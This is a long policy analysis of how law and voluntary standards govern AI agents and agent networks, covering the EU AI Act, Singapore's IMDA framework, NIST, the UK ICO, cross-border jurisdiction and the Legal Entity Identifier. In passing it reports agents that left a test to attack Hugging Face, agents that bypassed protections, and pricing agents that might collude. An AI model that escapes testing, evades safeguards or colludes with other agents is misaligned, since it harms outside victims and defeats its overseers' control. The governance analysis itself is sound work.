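Many agents depend on a few powerful models. If a general-purpose model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", Article 55 requires its provider to test it, reduce that risk, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses systemic risk.

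The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these duties, tells providers to test models with the kinds of tools that agents use. It lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk. A model provider that follows the Code may therefore have to consider harm from agent networks before releasing a model, but it would not have to monitor each encounter between agents that other companies later build on the model.

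The Act might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, even if it had taken place in Europe. It excludes testing before a product goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. As with the AI Kill Switch Act, a regulator could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the test, and that it never covered the few agents running on a model already on sale.

### Providers outside the EU

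Article 2 applies the Act to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. An American company that sells a shopping agent in Portugal must therefore comply even if it has no office in Europe. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU. Foreign providers of general-purpose models must usually appoint a representative in the EU whom authorities can contact.

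The Act's reach is less clear when an agent deals with a European business on its own initiative. Suppose a Brazilian company sells an agent only in Brazil, and one user's agent books a hotel in Lisbon. Under the guidelines, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider of an interactive system under the disclosure rules. If the company's agents booked European hotels every day, it would struggle to argue that this use was unforeseeable. Even when the provider is outside the rules, EU authorities may still treat the agent's output as non-compliant.

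Someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes has no deployer obligations, but the agent's provider must still comply. Publishing an agent as free, open-source software doesn't remove the disclosure duty.

### A shopping agent applies for credit

An example with two agents shows how these rules combine. Suppose that in 2028 Inês, who lives in Lisbon, asks her shopping agent to buy a €900 refrigerator in instalments at the best available rate. An American company provides the agent, which it built on its own highly capable model. The company's instructions and contracts limit the agent to shopping and exclude high-risk uses.

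The shopping agent applies to fifteen lenders within a minute. One is a Portuguese bank that built its own credit-scoring agent and launched it in January 2028, after the new deadline. The bank's agent treats many recent applications as a sign of financial trouble, so it gives Inês a low score and refuses the loan. Both agents have worked as intended. Comparing offers is sensible, and the bank's rule may work well for human applicants, who rarely apply to fifteen lenders in a minute.

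| | Shopping agent | Credit-scoring agent | Exchange between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | One entry for the product | None |
| Logs | No duty | Bank keeps records of relevant events | Bank's side only, as far as its logs cover it |
| Human oversight | No duty | Bank assigns trained staff | Nobody has to watch both agents |
| Monitoring after sale | No duty | Bank studies the agent's performance | Bank studies interactions "where relevant" |
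| Serious incidents | Reports only through the duties on its model | Bank reports | No joint report |
| Supervisor | The Commission's AI Office | A national financial supervisor | No authority for the exchange as a whole |

Some duties do apply to the bank's side of the exchange. Besides the analysis that Article 72 requires, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors from interacting with other systems. The bank might notice that applications now arrive in bursts and adjust its scoring, but it couldn't see why Inês's agent had applied so often or what happened at every other lender. The shopping agent's provider could see the whole pattern but has no duty to look for it.

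The Act also does not require the two companies to share what they know. Article 25 requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of AI systems, tools or components used in it, but the shopping agent is the bank's counterparty, not its supplier. The Act does address interactions, but its text suggests that no duty clearly covers this one as a whole.

The disclosure guidelines might help indirectly. A loan officer at one of the fifteen lenders might read an application, so a cautious provider would have the agent identify itself and Inês in every application. The bank could then train its scoring agent to treat a burst of applications from one shopping agent as a single search for credit.

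One refused refrigerator loan would not count as a serious incident. If the pattern of refusals shut out disabled people who depend on agents, it might breach discrimination law and become reportable, but a single bank could easily miss it. Inês could ask the bank to explain the role its agent played in the refusal and complain to the authorities, but the Act itself gives her no right to sue.

### Who checks that companies comply

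Most providers of high-risk systems will decide for themselves which risk category a system falls into and whether it meets the requirements. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40% of which had no clear risk category. They also argue that industry has too much influence over the detailed rules. Most members of the body that writes the technical standards come from industry, and its standards describe how to measure accuracy without setting a minimum. The Code of Practice lists safeguards for agents, such as ways to identify them, but lets providers decide which are suitable.

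National authorities and the AI Office divide enforcement between them. The 2026 amendments give the Office exclusive supervision of most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If Inês's shopping agent used another company's model instead, a national authority would supervise the agent and the Office would supervise the model. The financial supervisor would remain responsible for the bank.

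Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this division could delay action. The AI Office can investigate and fine companies, but it needs national authorities to enforce an inspection that a company obstructs. If a national authority suspects a problem with a system the Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. A popular shopping agent could make millions of purchases in that time. Authorities can also ask online services to restrict access to a system, which may be quicker than pursuing a provider abroad.

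They also doubt that the authorities have enough experts. The AI Office reportedly had 125 staff across all its work in late 2025, against a target of 140. METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents. The Office paid senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. The pay gap suggests that the Office will struggle to recruit specialists in agents, though the staff numbers don't establish how many people it needs.

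The Commission's view that the existing definitions cover agents addresses only part of this criticism. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that the Act applies to agents but object that its rules fit them badly. The amendments address the criticism better because they put more systems under one supervisor and require adequate resources for the AI Office, though they don't specify staff numbers or a budget. Central supervision should help most when one company makes both the agent and its model.

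For networks, Gardhouse and colleagues propose that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already supply under the Act. That body could then see when several providers were reporting similar incidents. Pooling the information would not explain Inês's refusal, because the shopping agent's provider would have no duty to report anything about the fifteen applications.

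## Ethical guidelines, voluntary codes and technical standards

The European Union leaves much of the detail of the AI Act to voluntary technical standards. Outside the EU, most advice specifically about agents is voluntary too. It takes the form of ethical guidelines, industry codes and technical standards, which differ in how precise they are and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

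| | Ethical guideline | Industry code | Technical standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual authors | Governments, professional bodies, academics | Companies or trade associations, sometimes with a regulator | Engineers in bodies such as the IETF or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) |
| Content | Values and advice | Promises about conduct | Detailed requirements that others can test |
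| Example for a hospital's purchasing agent | A person should remain accountable for what the agent buys | Members will have a person approve every order above €5,000 | Each approval must carry the time and the approver's digital signature, in a fixed format |
| Result of ignoring it | Criticism, at most | Loss of membership, or a claim that the company misled its customers | The agent may not work with other companies' systems, or may fail certification |

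Only the technical standard lets an outsider check a single order and get a clear answer. But a standard can be precise about something unimportant. For example, an agent could attach a correctly formatted approval to a bad purchase and still meet the standard.

Many documents mix these forms. An early industry example is OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023). It recommended checking that an agent suits its task, limiting its actions and requiring approval for risky ones, choosing cautious default behaviour, showing users what the agent is doing, monitoring it automatically, making its actions traceable to somebody, and keeping the ability to switch it off. OpenAI offered these practices as proposals for discussion, not as promises, and left many details open. Most of the practices reappear in later government guidance.

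### Singapore's framework for agents

One of the most detailed government guidelines comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The minister for digital development launched it at Davos on 22 January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). After more than 60 companies commented, IMDA published a revised version in May. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

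IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts, which ask organisations that deploy agents to:

1. assess the risks in advance and limit what each agent can reach and do;
2. make named people accountable and keep human oversight effective;
3. build in technical controls, test the agents, introduce them gradually and monitor them;
4. tell users what the agents can do, and train staff who work with them.

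Risk depends partly on whether somebody can undo a mistake. The software company Dayos, one of IMDA's examples, uses an agent for its own staff's IT requests. The agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

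IMDA prefers limits that an agent can't ignore. If an agent should never delete customer records, the deployer should block its access to the delete function, not just tell the agent not to use it. Each agent should also have a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. A central system should issue and track these identities, so in effect IMDA asks each organisation to keep a private agent register.

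The framework is less helpful when agents have different owners. IMDA warns that pricing agents from several companies might collude, and that testing gets harder when an organisation can't see inside another party's system. But its advice on outside parties is mostly about vendors. It says deployers should settle responsibilities in contracts, ask vendors what their agents can do and how they handle data, and look for features such as logs of tool use. If a vendor doesn't offer these features, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less access.

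In the case of Nadia's wrong ticket, the assistant's company could have used this advice because it chose the booking agent. Its contract could have required the booking agent to confirm the destination and refund terms before paying. The Portuguese bank that refused Inês a loan couldn't have done this, because it hadn't chosen her shopping agent and had no contract with the agent's provider.

The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's examples, is more cautious. By default, it requires agents that come with a vendor's software to stay inside that vendor's system. This prevents an agent network from forming and so avoids many of the risks.

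### The American standards initiative

In the United States, the standards institute NIST wants industry to write the standards for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* presents the project as a way to make agents secure and able to work together. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST will publish voluntary guidelines to inform industry's standards, help remove barriers between agent protocols, and research how agents can prove their identity. The initiative also aims to cement American dominance in the technology, so it is meant to promote agents as well as make them safer.

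So far the initiative has mainly produced questions and preparatory work. It began in February 2026 with a request for information on agent security, a concept paper on identity and authorisation, and plans for listening sessions with particular industries. NIST followed these with a series of blog posts on identity, and published the second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October.

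Other NIST publications from the autumn deal with related problems, using the term "super intelligence" for systems that most people call AI. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents, which is open for comment until 18 December. Shared terms would help companies recognise that they have suffered the same kind of attack. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting in May with more than 400 participants. Its list of future work includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, which matters a great deal when an incident involves several companies.

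*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, is the most practical of these documents. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. These include monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, preserving evidence, and making sure the agents are contained before restarting them. Companies should also coordinate with affected parties and notify the government. The practices apply to incidents during tests, which California's reporting law and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act exclude, so they fit the attack on Hugging Face better than either.

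### The UK's call for evidence

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which already binds companies and applies whenever an agent handles personal information. On 8 October 2026 it set out how it interprets this law for agents and asked companies to describe, by 20 November, how they deal with it. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) lists the six themes: security; transparency; accountability; automated decisions; fairness and the limits on reusing data; and the legal grounds for using it.

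Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts 30 requests for evidence from the ICO. Some concern tools that would also help to govern agent networks, such as tamper-evident logs that record an agent's identity and actions. The ICO also asks what developers should tell deployers so that both can work out who is the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use personal data. This may not be obvious when agents from three companies book one ticket.

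The responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which will cover more than agents. The ICO takes such codes into account when it enforces the law, so ignoring the code would be riskier for a company than ignoring IMDA's framework. The government must pass secondary legislation before the code can become statutory, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO updates on plans for supporting economic growth*.

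Pressure from a regulator can change companies' behaviour even without a new code. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten large developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, changed how they handle personal data or promised to after two years of scrutiny. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has since asked about agents that bypassed protections in tests and deployments. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

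The ICO concedes that policy alone can't solve many of the problems with agents. Its powers also depend on personal data being processed. If two companies' agents kept the price of steel high, they might not process any personal information, and the case would then belong to a competition authority.

### Five actions for agent networks

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have addressed agent networks more directly. In 2026 they brought together 40 experts in policy, law, ethics and technical research at a conference in Paris. Nine people, including Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and Patricia Paskov of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, contributed to the resulting memo and commented on drafts.

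Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* summarises the memo's five actions:

- **Identify:** develop standard agent identifiers and registers of models, so that people can attribute actions.
- **Evaluate:** test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude or come into conflict.
- **Monitor:** watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed at which agents act.
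- **Report:** create ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- **Incentivise:** use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward responsible behaviour.

The list combines most of the tools that researchers have proposed separately, and the second action addresses a weakness of company-by-company guidance. It remains unclear who should do all this. On the open internet, for instance, automatic containment would require someone with the power to stop strangers' agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of a follow-up seminar on 10 September, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), still included the question of which actors should develop, carry out and oversee the measures.

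### Are voluntary rules enough for now?

Governments could leave agents to voluntary rules until the technology settles down. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. Agents change faster than legislatures can amend laws.
2. The companies that build and use agents understand the risks better than officials do.
3. These companies will follow good advice without compulsion, because failures cost them money and customers.
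4. The harm that occurs in the meantime will be smaller than the harm from a badly designed law.

Recent events support the first premise. The agent framework OpenClaw went viral in January 2026, and in May IMDA published advice on using it safely. NIST and its partners released their ten practices about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. The EU, meanwhile, had to postpone many of its rules for high-risk systems. The second premise is also plausible, and the comments from 60 companies probably made Singapore's framework more practical.

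The third premise is much weaker, because careless operators don't sign up to voluntary rules. Someone who sets up OpenClaw at home is unlikely to read a framework for organisations, and a fraudster would ignore it. Defenders of voluntary rules can reply that large companies run many of the agents that matter, and that cloud hosts and payment firms can refuse customers who take no precautions. A law wouldn't reach every fraudster either. But even a company that knows the right advice may not follow it. OpenAI recommended automatic monitoring in 2023, yet in July 2026 its tools raised an alert only about six days after Hugging Face had cut off OpenAI's agents.

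Outsiders also find it hard to check whether a company follows a broad principle such as "meaningful human oversight". IMDA proposes measuring it, for example by tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's requests and how long they take. But a reviewer who rejects 2 of 1,000 requests may have done a perfect job if only two were wrong, or missed at least 48 if 50 were wrong, so the rejection rate is useful only for deciding where to look. A company could learn more by slipping in 20 requests that it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches. An industry code could then require a minimum score, which an auditor could verify.

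A harder problem is that each company judges only its own agents. IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as individually, but a deployer can do this only with agents it has access to. Outside testers solve part of the problem. The consultancy Knovel, for example, tested whether an agent system at the property company City Developments Limited would leak information, using seven accounts with different permissions to try to extract data each account wasn't allowed to see. The test was independent but still covered only one company's system. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* argues that test environments should contain several interacting agents. Competitors could voluntarily build such an environment together, though each would have to expose its agent to the others.

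The fourth premise depends on who bears the losses. If Dayos's agent mishandles a password reset, Dayos suffers and has every reason to fix the problem. When an agent attacks a stranger's computers, the stranger pays for much of the damage, while the agent's owner has saved money by not taking precautions. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complains that NIST's approach leaves victims dangerously exposed. The ten practices include coordinating with affected parties, but a victim can't compel a company to follow them.

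Rapid change is therefore a better reason to make rules easy to revise than to make them voluntary. A law could require companies to monitor risky agents and leave the method to a standard that engineers update every year. Voluntary rules seem sufficient where the deployer suffers most of the harm from a mistake and can undo it. China's Opinions similarly rely on self-regulation for everyday office agents but not for sensitive sectors.

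### How voluntary rules gain force

Large buyers can make a voluntary standard hard to avoid, although their purchasing rules put direct pressure only on companies that want the contract. Since the end of 2017, the Pentagon has required contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow security guidelines from NIST. For years it largely took contractors' word that they complied, but in November 2025 it began phasing in a certification programme. The Stop Rogue AI Act would use government contracts in a similar way for agents. In Britain, the ICO plans guidance for public bodies and other organisations that buy AI tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO sets out plans for statutory AI code of practice*.

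Insurers can demand precautions as a condition of cover. In the 1890s, American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical goods. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is trying something similar for agents. In 2025 it introduced AIUC-1, a standard it combines with audits and insurance. An insurer has more reason to check carefully than TRUSTe did with its privacy seals, because the insurer pays when a customer's agent causes covered losses.

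But agents are hard to insure because many of them share a model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a €1 million claim in a year. It can expect to pay about €10 million, and if the failures are independent, it will very rarely pay more than €20 million. If a single fault in a shared model would hit all 1,000 companies at once, the average cost is still €10 million, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of paying €1 billion. It might limit or refuse cover, and then any standard it sets for its customers would have little influence.

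Certification lets customers rely on an auditor's check. Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. The auditor examines how the company assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects problems, so the certificate doesn't guarantee that any particular agent behaves well. Under the AI Act, if a provider of a high-risk system follows an officially recognised European standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider that uses another method has to show that this method meets them.

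Courts can also use a voluntary standard to decide what a careful company would have done. UK courts must take the ICO's statutory code on children's online privacy into account where it is relevant. An Ohio law of 2018 gives companies a defence against some claims over data breaches if they follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes proposals to reduce the liability of deployers who log and disclose what their agents do. Such a rule would make it easier for people harmed by an agent to find out what went wrong, but it might reduce the compensation they could recover.

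A company can be held liable even when it follows common practice. In 1928, two American tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners provided radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) an appeals court held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. A court could likewise hold companies liable for running agents without monitoring them, even if most of their competitors did the same.

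The threat of liability may still have less effect on agents than it had on tugs. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work well on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. A tug owner who feared a lawsuit could buy a radio, but a company that buys monitoring software for the same reason may not be able to predict which of its agents' decisions will cause harm.

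## Rules for agents that cross borders

A court can order a company in its own country to monitor its agents, but an agent's principal, provider, computers and victims may all be in different countries. Several of those countries may then want to apply their own law, but often none of them can enforce it against everyone involved.

### Grounds for a country's authority

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists several places whose law could apply to an AI system: where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects are. A country or bloc can also claim authority because a company sells to its market, as the EU does in the AI Act.

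Suppose a toy distributor in Brazil uses an agent to look for cheap stock. An American company provides the agent and sells it in Brazil, and the distributor runs it on rented computers in Finland. The agent starts hundreds of helper agents to compare prices. They send so many requests to a Japanese wholesaler's website that it goes down for two days, costing the wholesaler $200,000.

| Ground for authority | Country | Why its law might apply | What it could do |
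|---|---|---|---|
| Where the principal lives | Brazil | The distributor set the task and hoped to gain from it | Fine the distributor or make it pay |
| Where the provider is established | United States | The provider can change the agent for every customer | Order the provider to fix the agent |
| Where the computers are | Finland | The requests came from machines on its territory | Order the host to disconnect the agent |
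| Where the harm occurs | Japan | The wholesaler lost money there | Investigate, and hear the wholesaler's claim |
| Which market the provider serves | Brazil | The provider earns money from Brazilian customers | Ban sales of the agent |

Japan has the strongest reason to act but little power to do so, because the distributor, the provider and the host are all abroad. Finland could probably stop the agent fastest, but it has the weakest link to the case because the distributor could have rented computers almost anywhere. The distributor could also move the agent elsewhere within minutes.

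Overlapping claims of jurisdiction can subject a company to contradictory orders. A Japanese court might order the American provider to keep the agent's logs as evidence, while a Brazilian authority orders it to delete them because they contain personal data.

In other cases, no country has a claim worth pursuing. Suppose somebody runs agents on an open-weight model, using computers in several countries, and cheats 50,000 people in 60 countries out of €2 each. The total loss is €100,000, but the average per country is less than €1,700. Few police forces would start an international investigation over that.

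*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests that, before they act, AI systems could work out which country's law applies using regularly updated legal databases. Such a check might have warned the purchasing agent that overloading a website is illegal in Japan. It wouldn't help an agent that faces two contradictory laws, or an agent whose owner doesn't want it to check.

### Making, investigating and enforcing rules

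A country can make rules about events abroad much more easily than it can investigate or punish people there. In 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch after the steamer reached Istanbul. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Turkey could apply its own law to the collision, but added that no state may exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Turkey could try the officer because he was in Istanbul, but an AI agent's provider may never send anyone to the country where its agent causes harm.

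*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that the UK could extend its criminal law to more of the crimes that agents help to commit across borders. Parliament could do this alone, but British police would still need another country's help to search a server or arrest a suspect there.

Fines can be hard for regulators to enforce against companies abroad. Data protection authorities in France, Italy and Greece each fined the American facial-recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes the regulators' authority over it, and they have struggled to collect the money.

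A private victim also needs foreign help. If a Japanese court ordered the Brazilian distributor to pay the wholesaler, the wholesaler would have to ask Brazil's Superior Court of Justice to recognise the judgment before it could seize the distributor's assets. Companies that connect their agents deliberately have a better option, because they can agree in advance to settle disputes by arbitration. More than 170 countries have promised to enforce arbitrators' awards under the New York Convention of 1958. The wholesaler had no contract with the distributor, so it had no arbitration agreement to rely on.

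Japan might instead complain to the other governments. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, international law arguably requires states to take care that agents developed or used on their territory don't harm people abroad. But states are usually responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, and no central body enforces the duty.

### Getting logs from another country

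Police traditionally obtain foreign evidence through mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect it. If Japanese police wanted the American provider's logs, Japan would send a request to the US Department of Justice. Officials there would check it, and a prosecutor would ask a judge to order the provider to hand over the logs. A review group appointed by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. The police would also need help from Finland and Brazil.

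By then the logs may no longer exist. Even the EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, will normally require companies to keep logs for only six months. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty with about 80 members, partly solves this problem. One member can quickly ask another to have data preserved, through contact points open 24 hours a day. The data must then stay available for at least 60 days while the first country prepares its full request. All four countries in the example are members, but China, India and Russia have not joined.

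A second protocol to the convention would let investigators ask a foreign service provider directly for a customer's name, address and payment details. If the provider didn't answer within 30 days, the investigators could turn to its government. These details would help identify an agent's principal, but investigators would still need the slower route to read the agent's messages. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. It opened for signature in May 2022, and two years later only Serbia and Japan had ratified it.

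The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American service providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid American order, even if the data is stored abroad. It also allows agreements under which a foreign government can send its own orders directly to American providers in cases of serious crime. The first two agreements, with the UK and Australia, took effect in 2022 and 2024. These agreements avoid a separate government review of each request, but the United States makes them only with countries it trusts.

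The EU has gone further among its own members. Its e-evidence regulation, due to apply from August 2026, gives service providers ten days to answer an order from another member state, or eight hours in an emergency. Agents act much faster than that. Nadia's agents took 35 seconds to get from her request to the wrong ticket, so in eight hours they could have made more than 800 such bookings one after another. Getting evidence faster will help courts decide who was responsible, but it will rarely help anyone stop an agent in time.

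These routes are mainly for criminal cases. The wholesaler could use Section 1782, an American law that lets parties to foreign lawsuits ask a US federal court to order somebody in its district to provide evidence. The wholesaler might get the provider's logs this way without police help, but it would have to pay American lawyers.

### Shared technical standards

Engineers can agree on formats for identifiers and logs before governments agree on laws. On the internet, computers in China and the United States exchange data in the same formats, although the two countries have very different rules about what people may publish. However, voluntary standards can spread slowly. Engineers published Internet Protocol version 6 in the 1990s because the older version would run out of addresses, but about half of Google's users still connected through the older version in 2025.

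ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes a workshop whose participants agreed that the world needs common definitions of how agents interact and what makes them secure and trustworthy. American officials and companies are also promoting common protocols. Officials from the White House and the Commerce Department discussed these protocols with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI at a panel in India, which Digital Watch covers in *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

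China's Opinions promote national standards for connecting agents, as well as compatibility with open-source chips and domestic operating systems. Geopolitechs warns that completely incompatible Chinese and American systems could split the AI world much as the internet has split. A Chinese factory's agent might then be unable to read a German supplier's credentials. Companies could build translation software, but it might lose details such as the limits on an agent's authority.

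The separation is still far from complete. The Opinions also call for China to help write international standards, and Huawei and Lenovo have joined a Linux Foundation association working on agent standards. According to Geopolitechs, countries will need some agreement on safety protocols, traceable logs, permissions and risk controls, even without a single global standard. Common formats would let a Japanese investigator read an American log, but they wouldn't oblige the American company to provide it.

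### Mutual recognition of registers and certificates

Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own register or certificates and accepts those of other countries. Arbel and colleagues expect their A-corp register to need international coordination eventually, and point to how American states recognise one another's companies. In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), the US Supreme Court held that a company created in one state could make contracts in another unless that state forbade it. A country could similarly let foreign A-corps do business unless it had a reason to exclude them. A drawback of the American system is that companies can choose the state whose law suits them best.

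Recognition between countries takes longer because regulators have to trust one another's checks. In 1998, the EU and the United States agreed in principle to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. The two sides began to rely on those inspections only in 2017, after assessing how each other's inspectors worked. An agreement on agent certificates might be quicker for simple facts, such as which company holds a domain, than for judgements about whether an agent is safe.

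*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese system that keeps an agent's owner anonymous but traceable. According to the paper, countries have no agreement to recognize each other's agent identities. The system depends on Chinese institutions, so a European service couldn't simply accept its identities, just as a border guard wouldn't accept a Chinese national ID card as a passport. The paper also says that countries with a strong rule of law should refuse when countries without equivalent legal protections ask them to trace an agent's owner. It predicts that this will split the agent economy, and proposes testing the prediction against the recognition agreements that countries sign.

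### The Legal Entity Identifier

The best existing model for a worldwide register of agents is the one for companies. When the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, other banks and regulators struggled to work out who owed what to whom, because different systems identified the same company in different ways. The G20, a group of major economies, backed a common code in 2011 and endorsed a design for it in 2012. The result was the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for looking up a company's name, address and, where it has one, parent company.

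The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Implementation of the Legal Entity Identifier* (2019) describes the system's three layers. Local issuers (33 in 2019), such as stock exchanges and business registries, give out the codes. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) accredits the issuers and publishes their entries in one free database. A committee of more than 70 public authorities oversees the foundation. Governments don't need to negotiate recognition of each other's codes because every issuer follows the same rules.

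To get a code, a company supplies its own details and the issuer checks them against reliable sources, such as a business register. The company is supposed to confirm the details every year. In almost all countries in 2019, it could get a code for $65 or less and renew it for $50 or less.

The system works well where regulators require it. By 2019, companies reporting derivatives trades had LEIs for nearly 100% of the outstanding value in most of the countries reviewed. But only 2% to 7% of all eligible entities had an LEI in Canada, the EU and the United States, and the share was much lower in other places. The Financial Stability Board found that legal requirements had driven adoption, and that too few companies had an LEI for voluntary use to spread. Small companies had to pay for the LEI, while regulators and large banks got most of the benefit.

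Many entries are also out of date. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) counted 3.1 million active codes at the end of June, of which 62% were in good standing. The other 1.2 million or so still identify a company, but nobody has confirmed its details on time. Japan's renewal rate was 89.8%, while 97.8% of China's codes went unrenewed. LEI Worldwide, a company that sells LEIs, calculates that 60% of American codes had lapsed by April, compared with 15% of Indian ones. It notes that India's central bank ties the code to companies' current banking obligations, so an Indian company has more reason to renew.

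A legal entity identifier (LEI) doesn't always show who controls a company. The system counts only parents that include the company in their own accounts, so an individual who owned a shell company wouldn't appear as its parent. In 2026, 89% of registered entities reported having no direct parent in this sense.

GLEIF now wants to use the system for agents. GLEIF (2026) explores how the verifiable LEI, a digital credential based on the code, could help prove which organisation an agent acts for when it makes payments. Its chief executive argues that the law already assigns responsibility for agents, but that there is no fast way to prove who authorised them (Kech, 2026, *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*). GLEIF would gain from wider use of the system, but others are also testing it. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reports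 on a prototype from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Hood (2026), in *AGTP-LEI*, proposes a technical format for linking agents to LEIs, but it is an individual's draft and expires in May 2027.

If the Brazilian distributor's agent had presented such a credential, the Japanese wholesaler could have found out within seconds whom to call. The wholesaler still couldn't have identified which of the hundreds of helpers was at fault. The system also wouldn't cover most private individuals, such as Nadia, because it was built for organisations.

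Agents would make the problem of outdated entries worse. Companies rarely change their names and addresses, but an agent's model, tools and permissions may change every week, so a yearly check would be almost useless. A worldwide agent register would probably work best if it identified companies by their LEIs and left fast-changing facts to each agent's provider, who would have a legal duty to update them.

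### An international body

An international body could check whether national registers are accurate and warn others about those that aren't. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, does something similar to combat money laundering. It writes standards, has experts from other countries assess how each country applies them, and publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. It can't fine anyone, but banks treat business with listed countries more cautiously, which gives governments a strong reason to improve.

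More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the task force's standards, though many apply them poorly. In 2022, the task force reported that about half of the 120 countries it had assessed had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but that fewer than one in ten were effective at it. An agent register could have the same weakness, because passing a registration law is much easier than checking the entries.

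Owners can register their agents wherever the checks are weakest, and national governments can't solve this problem alone. A list of lax registers would help address it, because businesses could then demand more evidence from agents registered there. But listing a country also harms its honest companies, so the body that keeps the list would have to base its decisions on good evidence and let countries challenge them.

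The United Nations has created two bodies with more limited tasks. As Just Security explains, a scientific panel of 40 experts assesses research on AI, and a Global Dialogue lets governments and others discuss how to govern it. Neither body inspects registers or investigates agents.

### A treaty

A treaty could settle in advance where a victim may sue and which defendant must pay. The Montreal Convention of 1999 does this for international flights. Airlines must compensate injured passengers up to about $200,000 each, even if the airline wasn't at fault. An airline can avoid paying more than that by proving that it wasn't negligent. The convention also lists the places where a passenger can sue, including the airline's home, the destination and, in some cases, the passenger's own country.

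About 140 parties have joined the convention, which took effect in 2003. It replaced a patchwork of rules based on the Warsaw Convention of 1929, under which passengers' rights could depend on which amendments their countries had accepted. A treaty on agents could give the Japanese wholesaler the right to sue at home and require Brazil to enforce the result.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Airlines are licensed and insured, and an aircraft can't land in a country unnoticed, but the owner of a harmful agent may be unknown and have no money. Treaties are also slow to change, so one that defined agents by today's technology might soon be obsolete. A narrower treaty on where victims can sue, how countries preserve logs and when they enforce one another's judgments would probably last longer.

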